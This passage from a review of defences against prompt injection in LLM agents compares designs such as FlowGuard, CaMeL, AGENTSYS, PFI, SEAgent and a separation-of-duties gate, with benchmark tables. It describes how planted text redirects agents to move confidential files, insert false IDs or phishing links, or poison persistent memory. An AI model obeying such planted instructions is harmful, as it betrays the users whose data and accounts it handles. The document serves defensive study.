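Multiplication means that the database joined two rows, and addition means that it merged the joined rows into one result. To limit prompt injection, an administrator adds a "sanitized" field to every table. The field starts as false in any row that a user or agent writes, and becomes true only after a check, such as a person's review or a search for forbidden patterns. The rule then removes o unless a₁, b₁ and b₂ are all sanitized. The assistant therefore cannot make the patient's note trusted by saving a copy of it.

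FlowGuard enforces the rule by rewriting the query, much as Pedro and colleagues' bookshop defence did for sensitive tables. The rewritten query calculates the check along with the answer, so the database does not have to record the full formula. Other rules can restrict changes. For example, one rule lets a user's status change only from "Created" to "Verified" and leaves the row unchanged if an agent attempts anything else.

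The result is only as good as the check that sets the field. A clinic can automatically verify that a phone number contains only digits, but it can't use a simple pattern to confirm that a free-text note is harmless. Without a review, the assistant would leave the new notes out of its summary, even though the receptionist asked for them. FlowGuard also handles one query at a time and does not yet have a way to enforce rules over a long series of queries and other tools.

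### Six designs that separate reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build an agent on this principle, each of which still leaves some attacks possible.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
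|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause one of the listed actions |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about his own document |
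| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Control the text that the second model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

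PFI is an elaborate version of the dual LLM pattern. CaMeL, the system in which Ji and colleagues got a guest's ID into an approved call, uses the code-then-execute pattern.

A fixed plan is safe only if the tools it uses are safe too. Suppose an assistant plans to find some files and move them, using one command for each step. A planted instruction could change the details of these commands so that the assistant finds confidential files and puts them on a public network drive, even though both commands seem harmless. A map-reduce design would be safer here because a separate model would read each file and report only whether it matched the search. At worst, a malicious file could cause the assistant to move that file to the wrong place.

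These restrictions make the agent somewhat less flexible. A database assistant can avoid planted text if a program analyses the query results and the model never reads them. But then the model cannot use the results to improve a query that didn't retrieve the right data.

*AGENTSYS* relaxes the separation to recover some of that flexibility. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a colleague's name and email address. A worker agent reads the tool's result and returns only a small structured record. Before the worker can use a tool that changes something, another model checks the call against the user's request. This model receives the earlier calls but not the outside text. If it rejects the call, a separate model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the tool's result, and the worker tries again.

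The main agent can choose its next step after seeing each result, which a fixed plan would not allow. But a text field can still contain an attacker's words, and the check on the worker's calls depends on a model's judgement.

### What the tests measured

The table compares attack success and task completion before and after each defence. AgentDojo tests agents on banking, travel, messaging and office work, and AgentBench OS tests them on command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues added new attacks to both. API-Bank contains no attacks and measures whether an agent makes the correct tool calls.

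| Defence | Benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | AgentDojo, extended | 81.4% → 0% | 81.4% → 61.9% |
| PFI | AgentBench OS, extended | 100% → 0% | 89.5% → 68.4% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% → 0% | Not reported |
| SEAgent | API-Bank | Not tested | 73.0% → 68.3% (correct calls) |
| FlowGuard | TPC-H, a set of database queries | Not tested | Not tested |
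| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |
| AGENTSYS | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |

The starting attack success rates on AgentDojo differ because the studies used different models and attacks. In Kim and colleagues' version, an attack also counted as successful if false data, such as a phishing link, ended up in an email or an answer.

PFI's zero attack success rates depend on how users respond to alerts. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the harness raised an alert, because the user might then refuse, but someone who approves every alert would still be exposed. Alerts are also a burden on users. PFI raised 1.49 per task on AgentDojo, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call. It also took 63% longer per task on AgentDojo and more than three times as long on AgentBench OS.

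Some of PFI's lost utility may be temporary. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that an ordinary agent completed and PFI did not. In 54.6% of them, the model had misused the data labels, and in another 21.3% it had asked the untrusted agent the wrong question. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old now. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes.

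SEAgent also reduced attack success to zero on InjecAgent, another benchmark. Without it, planted documents succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of harm. These results depend on correct labels, and Ji and colleagues chose the rules to cover the kinds of attack they then tested. They did not directly test attacks by malicious users, because they expected that keeping a separate history for each user would stop those attacks.

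Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's security and usefulness on different benchmarks, so they did not measure how many tasks it lost on AgentDojo, where its attack success rate was zero. On API-Bank, the average loss was under five points, but correctness on tasks with two tools fell from 74.4% to 50.0% when SEAgent managed the agent's memory. In a version without that memory, SEAgent wrongly blocked two legitimate tasks. Both used Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unfiltered, before making a health record or an appointment.

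FlowGuard's evaluation measured speed, but not how many attacks the "sanitized" field would stop or how many tasks it would disrupt. With one simple rule, most queries took almost no extra time, and the overhead was at least ten times smaller than with systems that record full provenance.

Wen and colleagues tested both CaMeL and AGENTSYS with GPT-4o-mini, so their comparison is fairer than one between results from separate studies. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Small models may be bad at writing the programs CaMeL needs, so the drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger model. AGENTSYS completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, probably because the model works better with shorter inputs.

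Separating the main agent from outside text accounted for most of the protection in AGENTSYS. Without a checking model or removal of instructions, 2.19% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 56.1% of tasks. Against the full system, attackers who knew the design and used a model to refine the attack after each failure raised the success rate from 0.78% to 2.06%, and to 6.94% in the banking tasks. The remaining risk is small, but it increases with repeated attempts, which do not weaken PFI's checks in the same way.

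### The price of a separate gatekeeper

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) tested a design in which one component drafts each action, another approves it, a third carries it out and a fourth audits the record. The study assumed that an attacker already fully controlled the commands the agent proposed.

Jing tested 117 commands designed to get around the rules. With no protection, 98.3% succeeded. A gate that checked the text of each command reduced this to 43.6%, the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. Putting a check outside the model was therefore not enough by itself, because the text gate missed dangerous commands in unfamiliar forms. The sandbox restricted the effects of commands however the attacker wrote them.

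The complete system also blocked six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The approval component had allowed all six, but the sandbox stopped them because its list of permitted folders was narrower. Matching the two lists might prevent many of these blocks.

For comparison, Jing gave three current models a written rule to seek approval before anything dangerous.

| System | Ordinary tasks not carried out | Attacks that succeeded |
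|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with a written rule | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 53 of 59 (89.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a written rule | 0 of 30 | 56 of 59 (94.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra with a written rule | 0 of 30 | 59 of 59 (100%) |
| Separated roles and sandbox | 6 of 54 (11.1%) | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

The figures make the models look worse than they are. Jing counted a request for confirmation as if the agent had approved the action and carried it out, although a person might have refused. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. The models were also tested on a smaller sample of cases than the separated system was.

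The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the commands in the real sandbox, 7.6% had an effect, but the two methods often disagreed about individual commands. The study has a single author and has not yet been peer reviewed, so its exact rates deserve less weight than the large gap between checking a command's text and restricting its effects.

### Protecting the stores

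Checks on actions can fail later if a data store does not keep a record of where its contents came from. Five safeguards could limit this problem, but there is much less evidence for them than for blocking tool calls.

Giving each user a separate memory prevents MINJA and the direct form of InjecMEM. SEAgent keeps users' histories apart, but Ji and colleagues argued for the benefit without measuring it. Separate memories do not protect against claims that a victim's own agent saves from a web page.

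Recording the origin of every stored entry helps limit the damage from text that returns in a later session. SEAgent clears the agent's input after each request and saves the user's queries and the tools' results, each with its origin and an identification number. A model selects the old entries that a new request needs but cannot rewrite them. SEAgent then restores the links between those entries and their sources, so a rule against passing external text to a payment tool still applies if text from a web page returns a week later.

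PFI also tracks the sources of summaries, so a summary of fifty forms counts as coming from all fifty patients. This is cautious, but it can mean treating a harmless summary as no more trustworthy than its least trusted source.

Both systems used these records in their attack tests, but AgentDojo and InjecAgent test attacks within one task, so the results do not show whether provenance stops an attack that takes effect in a later session. To find out, researchers could run the delayed attacks of Xie and colleagues with and without provenance, and measure injection, retrieval and use separately.

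Approval before writing means that the harness shows someone the proposed entry and its source, and saves the entry only if that person approves. In a shared memory, the approver should not be the person whose message produced the entry. The approver also needs a way to check the claim, such as access to the hospital's patient register.

Expiry deletes an entry after a set time unless someone renews it. This limits how long a false entry can do harm, but an attacker may need only a few days. Many of the rules that Wang and colleagues planted still worked after four intervening sessions, and a user could easily complete four sessions before a one-month expiry.

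Rollback restores an earlier version of a store, which undoes every change since the attack, including the legitimate ones. If the store records the provenance of each entry, an operator could instead remove only the entries that came from the malicious source and anything the agent derived from them. Rollback cannot recall a sent email or reverse a decision that someone made on false information.

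The evaluations of PFI, SEAgent, FlowGuard and AGENTSYS did not isolate the effect of approval before writing, and did not test expiry or rollback. There are sound reasons to use these three safeguards, but the evaluations do not show how much each one reduces attack success.

### Who writes the rules?

Critics of external enforcement can fairly ask who will write and maintain the rules when a company may have hundreds of tools. Ji and colleagues reply that labels reduce the work, because once someone has labelled each tool, a few general rules can cover many of them. For API-Bank, OpenAI's o1 model proposed labels for 52 tools and people corrected them. Kim and colleagues would have tool developers supply the labels and an app store review them.

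This makes the work manageable but doesn't eliminate it. Reasonable choices can still block legitimate tasks, as with the Wikipedia label, or miss an attack, as with the clinic's forms. The problem grows when many people set rules for their own data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* anticipates cases with millions of rules and leaves open how to combine them safely. A company could begin with the few tools that move money, change permissions or write to shared stores, since mistakes there do the most harm.

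### Tasks that depend on untrusted content

A more basic difficulty is that people want agents to read outside text and act on it, for example by following an installation guide or answering a customer's email. Defenders reply that many such tasks need outside data but not outside instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that an email assistant can usually choose its steps from the user's request alone, and then fill in names and dates from the messages.

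That is convincing for a request to reply to one particular email, but less so for a vague request, such as dealing with anything urgent. PFI can ask the user to approve the text as instructions, but she may not be able to judge an unfamiliar installation script. CaMeL loses tasks because its separation is strict, while AGENTSYS keeps them by letting some of the attacker's text through. An operator can also divide the work by risk, letting the agent sort email and draft replies freely but requiring a person's approval before it sends money or changes an account.

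### False data in an allowed action

External rules are weakest when an attack requires no forbidden action, as with the wrong guest ID in the smart home or the false revenue figure in Wang and colleagues' example. A system that checks only which tools an agent may use would allow both.

PFI is a partial defence because it tracks the data as well as the choice of tool. Before Kim and colleagues added it, false data reached an action or an answer in 34% to 89% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. After they added it, the harness raised an alert each time. But an alert shows only that a value came from outside, so the user must still decide whether it is true.

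The operator can specify who is allowed to supply certain values. The smart home could accept a new guest's ID only from the owner's contact list, and the clinic could accept a new phone number only from the patient it belongs to. NetInjectBench's Policy Gate applied the same principle by comparing each network change with an approval record.

No such rule can establish whether a plausible product review or a supplier's sales figures are accurate. The supplier is the proper source for those figures but may be lying. A company that relies on them needs a second source, such as its own delivery records, just as it would if an employee had entered the figures by hand.
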